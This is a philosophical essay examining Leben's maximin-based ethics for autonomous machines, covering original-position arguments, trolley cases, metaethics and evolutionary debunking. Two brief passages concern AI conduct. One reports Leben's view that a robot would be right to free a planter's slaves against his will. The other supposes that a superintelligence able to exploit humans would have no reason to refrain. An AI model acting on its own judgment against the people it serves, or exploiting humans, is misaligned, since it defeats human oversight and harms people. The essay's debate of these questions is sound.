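Leximin selects (4, 5). Nash and Gauthier both select (3, 10). A utilitarian who considers only outcomes where everybody gains selects (1, 14). All of them pass the cooperation test, which doesn't determine how to divide the benefits of cooperation. To get from this test to maximin, Leben needs independent support from the original position.

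### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the original position leads to utilitarianism. Leben illustrates the argument with a group of six people. Either each of them gets 10 units, or one gets 120 and the others get nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 10 units from the first option and 20 from the second. Leben agrees that a self-interested person should maximize expected value, so it seems that such a person should choose the second. The idea is older than Rawls's book. *Original Position Arguments*, by De Coninck and Van De Putte, quotes a 1945 paper in which William Vickrey proposed choosing an income distribution as if one had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position.

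The example makes Harsanyi's view look more reckless than it is. He was concerned with utility, and the first few units of food or medicine are usually worth more than later ones. If utility is the square root of the number of units, the equal option is worth about 3.2 and the gamble about 1.8, so Harsanyi's chooser would also take the equal option. But if utility keeps rising without limit, a large enough prize would lead that chooser to gamble, while no prize would lead a maximin chooser to do so.

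Leben replies that the veil should hide how many people hold each position. The choosers know that somebody gets nothing, but it might be five people or five million. They can't assign probabilities, so they choose the option with the best worst outcome. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) also bases maximin on this kind of uncertainty, following the statistician Abraham Wald, but it develops less cautious versions too, so people who don't know the odds need not consider only the worst case.

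Leben's theory also conflicts with itself, because leximin depends on how many people hold each position, which his veil was supposed to hide. Leximin prefers (1, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 2) because one person rather than two gets 1. Leben is aware of the issue and says that numbers matter when people's losses are equal, since many people suffering is worse than one person suffering to the same degree. That may be right, but it means the choosers know how many people hold each position, and Harsanyi can ask why they may not use this knowledge to work out their chances.

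Leben finally defends the thicker veil by arguing that the rule it generates always produces cooperation. If the veil is meant to support maximin independently, this argument is circular, because he chooses the veil for the rule it generates. Leben could accept that the veil gives no independent support, since he regards the original position as a useful fiction for producing cooperation. But his case for maximin would then depend entirely on the claim that maximin always produces cooperation, and Ann and Ben's game is a counterexample.

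### How much risk would a chooser accept?

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that a prominent Rawlsian reply to Harsanyi fails and that the real disagreement is over an assumption called continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity implies that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. If C is terrible, the chance of C may have to be tiny. Maximin violates continuity because it rejects any gamble that could turn out worse than B, however unlikely that is.

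People seem to accept such gambles all the time. Leben notes that about 210 of the three billion people who flew commercially in 2013 died, and that most of us accept this risk in order to travel. He deals with this by letting people consent to risks. Consent is a good reason to let them fly, but their willingness to fly is also evidence that self-interested people don't follow maximin.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) uses a principle close to continuity to argue against the 2017 version of Leben's rule. Keeling also objects that a *probability* of survival may not be a primary good, although survival is. Rawls's choosers distribute goods, whereas Leben's choose between gambles on a good, and it isn't obvious that the same rule should govern both.

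In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a car can brake, which leaves each of four pedestrians a 5 percent chance of survival, or swerve, which leaves its passenger a 1 percent chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99 percent chance. Under maximin, the car should brake, because the lowest chance of survival is then 5 percent rather than 1 percent. Yet on average 3.8 people die if it brakes and 1.0 if it swerves. If the pedestrians' chance were 1 percent and the passenger's 5 percent, maximin would favour swerving.

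Suppose it were certain that braking would kill the four pedestrians and swerving would kill only the passenger. The worst-off would do equally badly either way, and leximin would save the four. Keeling points out that leximin generally saves the greater number in such cases when the information is complete. It is hard to recommend such a rule to someone who might be any of the five, because it sacrifices four people over a difference of four percentage points but saves them once that difference disappears.

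Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, develops one position in between. She starts from Harsanyi's framework but allows choosers to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the resulting theory, everybody's well-being counts, but that of the relatively worse off counts for more. For instance, a cautious chooser might treat a one-in-six chance as if it were one in 36. They would refuse Leben's gamble for 120 units, which they would value at only 3.3, but accept it for 1,000, which they would value at 27.8.

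Experimental support for maximin is mixed. When Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups choose a rule for distributing income before the members knew their own shares, most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Very few chose to make the minimum as high as possible. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) found that thinking from behind the veil of ignorance made people more likely to save the greater number in moral dilemmas, but they told participants to assume an equal chance of being each person, which is Harsanyi's version of the veil rather than Leben's. In a result closer to Rawls, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) found that people who did not know their position in a group more often chose an AI assistant that would help the worst-off member. People's choices seem to depend a good deal on what they stand to lose and what the experimenter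 tells them about the odds.

### Dilemmas where nobody can gain without someone losing

Leben wants a moral theory mainly for hard cases, but the cooperation test often gives no answer in them. In his version of the trolley problem, five people lose 99 units each if no one acts, and a sixth person loses 99 if the trolley is diverted, so neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other.

Leben's 2017 rule sets aside all the tied losses, which leaves nothing to choose between, so the machine flips a coin. Leximin sets aside one loss on each side. Four more remain if the trolley goes straight on, so the machine diverts it. This change to the tie-break makes a large difference to what the machine does. Leben adopted leximin because the old rule could fail to select a Pareto-improvement, but he could have fixed that by checking for Pareto-improvements first and flipping a coin only if there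 were none. The cooperation test doesn't determine which of these repairs he should make.

Leximin agrees with utilitarianism here only because the losses are equal. If the sixth person lost 100 units rather than 99, leximin would favour letting the other five die.

A commitment to Pareto-improvements may lead to saving the greater number. *Save the Five* argues that it does, from the premise that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. A related argument concerns policies instead of single actions. Suppose six people know that a trolley will threaten five of them but not which five. A policy of diverting it gives each of them a five-in-six chance of escaping harm, while doing nothing gives each a one-in-six chance. All six would prefer to divert it, even if the person on the side track stood to lose 100 units rather than 99. In that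 case, leximin applied when the trolley comes would forbid what they had all wanted. Leben could avoid this by applying his test to policies, but he would have to let the choosers know their odds, and then he would have no answer to Harsanyi.

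## Can the evolved function of morality tell anyone what they ought to do?

Someone could agree with Leben that moral judgment evolved to produce cooperation and that maximin produces it best, and still prefer to exploit people. Leben responds with a theory of what moral claims are and where values come from.

Leben starts with the example that antibiotics treat an infection better than rubbing a potato on it. This is true whatever anyone thinks, but only relative to the goal of healing the patient. A doctor who says "you ought to take antibiotics" leaves out "if you want to recover" because nearly everyone wants to. Values of this kind are instrumental, and Leben says he has never seen another way to make sense of values "without the aid of magic".

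Leben argues that moral rules are strategies for solving cooperation problems. A strategy is an abstract object, like the Queen's Gambit opening in chess, which consists of the same moves whether or not anybody plays it or likes it. Similarly, a good strategy for repeated games would be good even if nobody had thought of it. Moral claims can therefore be true even if everyone disbelieves them, which is how Leben defines moral realism. This lets him say that slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it, and that a robot would be right to free a planter's slaves even though the planter would see it as a villain.

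The hard case is Gyges, a man in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to commit crimes. Leben models his situation as an Exploitation Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can force the other to cooperate forever. Leben concedes that such a player has no practical reason to be moral. Gyges still does wrong, because he is defecting and morality is a strategy of cooperation. But if someone tells him that morality requires him to stop, he can say "I don't care" without contradicting himself.

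### Kant, Foot and Gauthier

Immanuel Kant thought moral commands were categorical, meaning they apply to people whatever they want. Leben finds this incomprehensible, because he thinks a reason for action has to motivate whoever accepts it, and a command with no connection to anyone's goals couldn't do that. He sees categorical language as a bargaining tactic, often a useful one, like a rug salesman's claim that he doesn't even want to sell the rug.

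Leben is closer to the philosopher Philippa Foot, whose article "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" appeared in 1972. Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who insults the host is rude, even if the guest despises manners. Yet the rule gives that guest no reason to be polite, and Foot argued that morality might be no different. (She later changed her mind.)

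In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that self-interest can favor being the sort of person who keeps agreements, even when breaking one would bring a gain, because other people choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose Ethan cooperates only with people he thinks are trustworthy, and he judges them correctly four times out of five. If Sean is trustworthy, he gets 2 when Ethan trusts him and 1 when mistrust leads them both to defect, for an average of 1.8. If Sean is a cheat, he gets 3 when he fools Ethan and 1 when he doesn't, for an average of 1.4. Sean does better by being trustworthy as long as Ethan is right more than two-thirds of the time.

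Leben lists Gauthier among those who accept that Plato's challenge has no answer. That is fair in the case of Gyges, since nobody can judge the character of a man they can't see, but it understates what Gauthier's argument offers everyone else.

### Does the evolutionary history do any work?

David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. Leben thinks this is a problem only for categorical commands, since "if you want to recover, take antibiotics" follows from facts about antibiotics. He is right about that, but his conclusion that designers should build machines to follow maximin states no such condition. It depends on someone wanting cooperation, and an evolved function can't provide that desire. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but couples who use contraception aren't making a mistake about what they ought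 to do.

In 1903, G. E. Moore made a related objection. Whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, it still makes sense to ask whether things with that property are good. A person can understand that an action promotes cooperation and still wonder whether it is right. This objection isn't decisive, because people could once have understood the word "water" and still wondered whether water was H2O, which it is. Leben could say that people can discover in the same way that morality is cooperative strategy. Even so, learning what "morality" refers to wouldn't give anyone a reason to care about it.

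A better answer is that people already want the benefits of cooperation, much as patients want to be healthy. But then their reason to cooperate comes entirely from that shared goal, not from morality's evolved function. If researchers discovered that moral judgment had begun as a way of impressing mates, people would have just as much reason to escape from Prisoner's Dilemmas as they do now.

The comparison with health is also imperfect, because antibiotics help the patient who takes them, whereas Sean's cooperation helps Ethan and loses Sean a point. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so anyone who can set a rule for both of them, such as a legislature or an engineer who programs every car on the road, has a reason to make them cooperate. Their shared preference doesn't give Sean a reason to cooperate when he is deciding only for himself. This makes instrumental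 values a better foundation for designing machines than for telling individuals how to live.

Morality's evolutionary history might be evidence about what morality does for people now. Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, argues that this history is weak evidence unless the conditions that gave a trait its function still hold. A polar bear's white fur serves as camouflage because the Arctic was white when the fur evolved and is still white. If bears in the Amazon kept white fur for a thousand generations, something other than camouflage would have to explain it.

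The usual evolutionary stories about morality involve bands of 50 to 150 people who met face to face and could starve if too many of them cheated. Smyth notes that Axelrod's models need at least a 50 percent chance that two individuals will meet again, and in some cases 99.4 percent. This threshold matters to Leben's claim that morality nearly always serves people's long-term interests better than force. Suppose Sean plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the ordinary payoffs against Ethan, who uses Tit-for-Tat. If each round has a 60 percent chance of leading to another, Sean expects 5 points in total from steady cooperation and 4.5 from steady defection. At 40 percent, which is closer to many dealings in a modern city, he expects 3.3 from cooperation and 3.7 from defection.

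Leben could reply that police and courts now punish people who cheat strangers. Smyth would agree, but add that these institutions may have taken over morality's old function. Morality may also have acquired new functions. Smyth cites research by Timothy Ryan, who found that politicians who reject compromise in moral terms are more likely to win elections, so moral language may now help to keep people divided. Smyth argues that morality's ancient history can't show that it still produces cooperation, not that it has stopped doing so.

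### Can Gyges believe that he is doing wrong?

Leben rejects Kant's categorical reasons because he thinks moral beliefs motivate the people who hold them. He says nobody can genuinely believe that they ought to take care of their children and not care about them. Yet he allows that Gyges could accept that morality forbids his actions and not care at all.

These claims are compatible if they concern different beliefs. "Morality requires me to stop" is a claim about what a strategy recommends, and Gyges can believe it without being motivated to stop, just as someone who never plays chess can believe a fact about the Queen's Gambit. Someone who sincerely says "I ought to stop" also endorses the strategy, and that endorsement motivates them. This reading fits Leben's text, which describes reasons as motivating the person who endorses them.

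However, the objective truths in Leben's theory are truths about which actions follow from a strategy, and there are equally objective truths about Hawk, the strategy of always defecting. Under Hawk, Gyges should carry on. Even if the word "morality" refers to cooperative strategies rather than to Hawk, that gives Gyges no reason to prefer them.

Leben defines a hypothetical imperative as a command that applies only to agents who have the relevant goal. Gyges doesn't have the goal of cooperating, so a hypothetical rule against exploitation shouldn't apply to him, yet Leben says Gyges breaks it. Foot's view of etiquette could resolve this inconsistency, because it allows a rule to apply to people without giving them a reason to follow it. But a rule that applies to people whatever they want is categorical in one sense, so Leben has grounds to reject only the stronger claim that such a rule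 gives everyone a reason to follow it.

It isn't clear that the Exploitation Game is a cooperation problem. Leben says it is, because the payoffs stay essentially the same. But if Ethan has to cooperate, only Sean has a choice. Sean can take 2 and leave Ethan with 2, or take 3 and leave Ethan with 0. He takes 3, and since no outcome gives him more, there is no universal Pareto-improvement on the equilibrium. By Leben's own definition, the cooperation test doesn't apply to permanent slavery of this kind.

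Leben could analyze the game as if Ethan were free to refuse. It would then be an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and exploitation would fail the test. But this sets the master's power aside because he ought not to have it, and the theory was supposed to support that judgment.

Few people are as detached as Gyges. Sterelny and Fraser (2016), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that selection made people genuinely moral because being moral usually benefited them. People don't decide case by case whether to feel guilty, so their moral views move them at least somewhat even when they would rather be unmoved. Sterelny and Fraser call this commitment "ballistic", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This plausibly explains why moral rules feel authoritative, but it wouldn't show Gyges that he was making a mistake if he managed to lose the feeling.

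### Why discard favouritism?

Leben wants to keep people's evolved favouritism towards relatives and their own groups out of machines. He criticizes a learning model by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum for letting attachments determine how much each person counts. He thinks that whom a machine happens to meet is an arbitrary basis for deciding who matters. When students defend eating animals on the grounds that animals belong to other species, he asks whether Captain Kirk may eat Mr. Spock.

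Calling something arbitrary requires a standard. Evolved function doesn't provide one, because helping relatives is as much a product of selection as returning favours. If the standard is the impartiality of the original position, Leben is assuming part of the moral theory he set out to justify.

Cooperation gives Leben a better answer in some cases. Derek Parfit described dilemmas in which parents who each put their own child first leave their children worse off. Suppose each of two parents can give 1 unit of some benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's. Each child gets 1 if both parents favour their own, and 2 if both help the other's. If only one parent favours their own child, that child gets 3 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so favouritism fails the cooperation test here without any appeal to impartiality.

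But some ugly arrangements also pass the test. If two petrol stations stop undercutting each other, both make more money, and if two clans stop fighting in order to raid a third, both gain. These are universal Pareto-improvements for the parties to the deal. Leben would surely reply, as he should, that the customers and the third clan are players too, but the definition of a cooperation problem doesn't specify who counts as a player.

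Philip Kitcher, who defends a related theory in *The Ethical Project* (2011), faces a similar difficulty. He argues that ethics began as a way to remedy failures of altruism within small groups, and he hopes to extend it to all of humanity. Buchanan replies in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher equivocates about this original function and that his explanation of ethics is too meagre to lead to a cosmopolitan morality.

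### Animals and children

The philosopher Tom Regan objected that a morality based on a contract gives no direct protection to animals, young children or people with severe mental disabilities, since they can't understand a contract. Gauthier accepted much of this and excluded those who can't take part in mutual benefit from the morality he defended. Leben doesn't exclude them, because he says that a player in a cooperation game needs only preferences and that the contract is hypothetical. We can therefore imagine what an animal would choose if it were rational and in the original position.

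Having preferences, as Leben describes it, is a very low bar. He says that plants prefer sunlight to darkness "in a very real sense", which would seem to make them players too. Preferences are also not enough for a cooperation problem, which requires an outcome that both sides prefer to the equilibrium. Leben suggests that farm animals could trade milk and eggs for a safe life and a painless death. But a farmer who profits most from caging hens would lose money by giving them more room, and the hens can't refuse to lay until he does, so this is another case of the Exploitation Game. The hen's protection comes from the thought that one might have been the hen, and the benefits of cooperation don't explain why a farmer should take that thought seriously.

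Children are easier to include, since most grow up to cooperate with other people. Someone who will never be able to return a favour depends on the veil of ignorance to be included, as the hen does.

Leben includes animals in moral consideration but ranks them below humans. His machines would consider an animal's primary goods only when no human stood to lose any. He defends this with John Stuart Mill's argument that anybody who knew both kinds of life would prefer the human one. That is probably true, but it is hard to reconcile with maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off. If being a hen is worse than being a human, maximin should favour the hen. Leben could reply that he compares losses, and that a human loses more by dying than a hen does. This would justify saving the human when both lives are at stake, but not ignoring a hen's death to spare a human a minor injury.

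Leben also considers a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above other animals. He calls it a "happy result" that the best solution to cooperation problems takes weaker minds into account. But a superintelligence that could exploit humans permanently would, like Gyges, have no practical reason to use that solution unless its designers had already given it one.

### Evolutionary debunking

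Other philosophers think the evolution of morality undermines moral realism. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street gives realists two options. They can say that selection shaped people's values without regard to any moral truth, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those values to be true. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, but Street thinks this is a worse scientific hypothesis than the simpler one that certain values helped people survive and have children. Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that an evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs doesn't require any of them to be true, so people aren't justified in holding them.

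Leben replies that truths about strategies depend on how people interact, but not on what people think about those strategies. Similarly, "Sleep improves memory" depends on there being people who sleep, but their believing it doesn't make it true. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that evolved moral beliefs could be true only by coincidence. If moral truths are truths about what makes cooperation work, selection could favour people who noticed them, because cooperation helps people survive and reproduce.

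Sterelny and Fraser develop this reply in more detail and more cautiously. They identify moral truths with the rules in near-optimal sets of norms, meaning sets that would help a group generate large and suitably shared gains from cooperation. They compare everyday morality to ancient astronomy, which was badly wrong about what the planets were but still let people navigate and keep a calendar because it tracked real patterns in the sky. Beliefs about witches had no such practical success, since burning witches did not protect harvests. In their view, some moral thinking tracks the conditions for cooperation, while some signals loyalty to a group or serves the interests of the powerful. This distinction gives Leben a principled way to keep some evolved judgments and drop others, but he would have to give up the idea that morality has one function.

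They openly discuss an awkward implication of their view. They think that people came to reject cruelty as public entertainment partly because a rule against cruelty supports cooperation. They conjecture that moral responses to cruelty would have been different if human psychology had made cooperation depend on wide support for cruel punishments. Their theory seems to imply that the moral truth would have been different too. Some readers will accept this, but others will conclude that cruelty is wrong for a reason that has little to do with cooperation.

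In Sterelny's description, Kitcher avoids the question of tracking by defending moral thinking as part of an essential social technology rather than as a means of detecting facts. On Kitcher's account, ethical progress means better serving morality's original function and others that emerge later, and ethical truths are the rules that people adopt through such progress and keep through all later progress. The reviewer of Kitcher's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that functions provide an objective account of "progress" in this sense, but asks whether the argument involves a sleight of hand. Moore's question also applies, since a practice can serve its function better even if that function is not worth serving.

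*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. If natural selection didn't produce morality, their arguments are seriously weakened. Leben's argument also loses some support, though he allows for cultural selection as well.

Leben agrees with the debunkers on some central points. Like Street, he thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they value. Joyce thinks that when people make moral judgments, they claim an authority over everyone that nothing has. Leben agrees, and explains the claim as a negotiating tactic. An evolutionary psychologist once told Leben that morality didn't exist, only adapted mechanisms for social cooperation. When Leben replied that this was roughly what he meant by morality, the psychologist accepted that in that sense it existed. They agreed about the facts. Leben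 is a realist about strategies, but he doesn't think that they give reasons to people who don't share the goal the strategies serve.

### "Cooperation for robots"

Readers who reject Leben's link between ethics and cooperation can still accept his fallback, "cooperation for robots", which avoids most of the objections above. Engineers who want their machines to help people cooperate don't need a theory of moral truth, and they can often set one rule for every machine they build, so the shared goal gives them a reason that it doesn't give Sean.

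But Leben would give up a good deal by adopting this fallback. A designer who wanted to protect the company's customers at everyone else's expense would no longer be making a mistake about ethics. If Leben could show that slavery was a cooperation problem, he could still say that a robot that freed slaves was serving cooperation, but not that it was doing the right thing. And the hen would have no claim on an engineer interested only in cooperation among people.

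A contract theory for machines can also start from an openly moral premise. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems should follow principles that people with different values would endorse through a fair process of deliberation. Working out such an agreement in full takes a lot of computation, so the systems would approximate it when resources are limited. The paper's case for contractualism is that it prevents one party from imposing its views on the others. This argument would not persuade Gyges any more than Leben's does. But on this view, what he does is wrong because he dominates other people, even when he has nothing to gain from cooperating with them.
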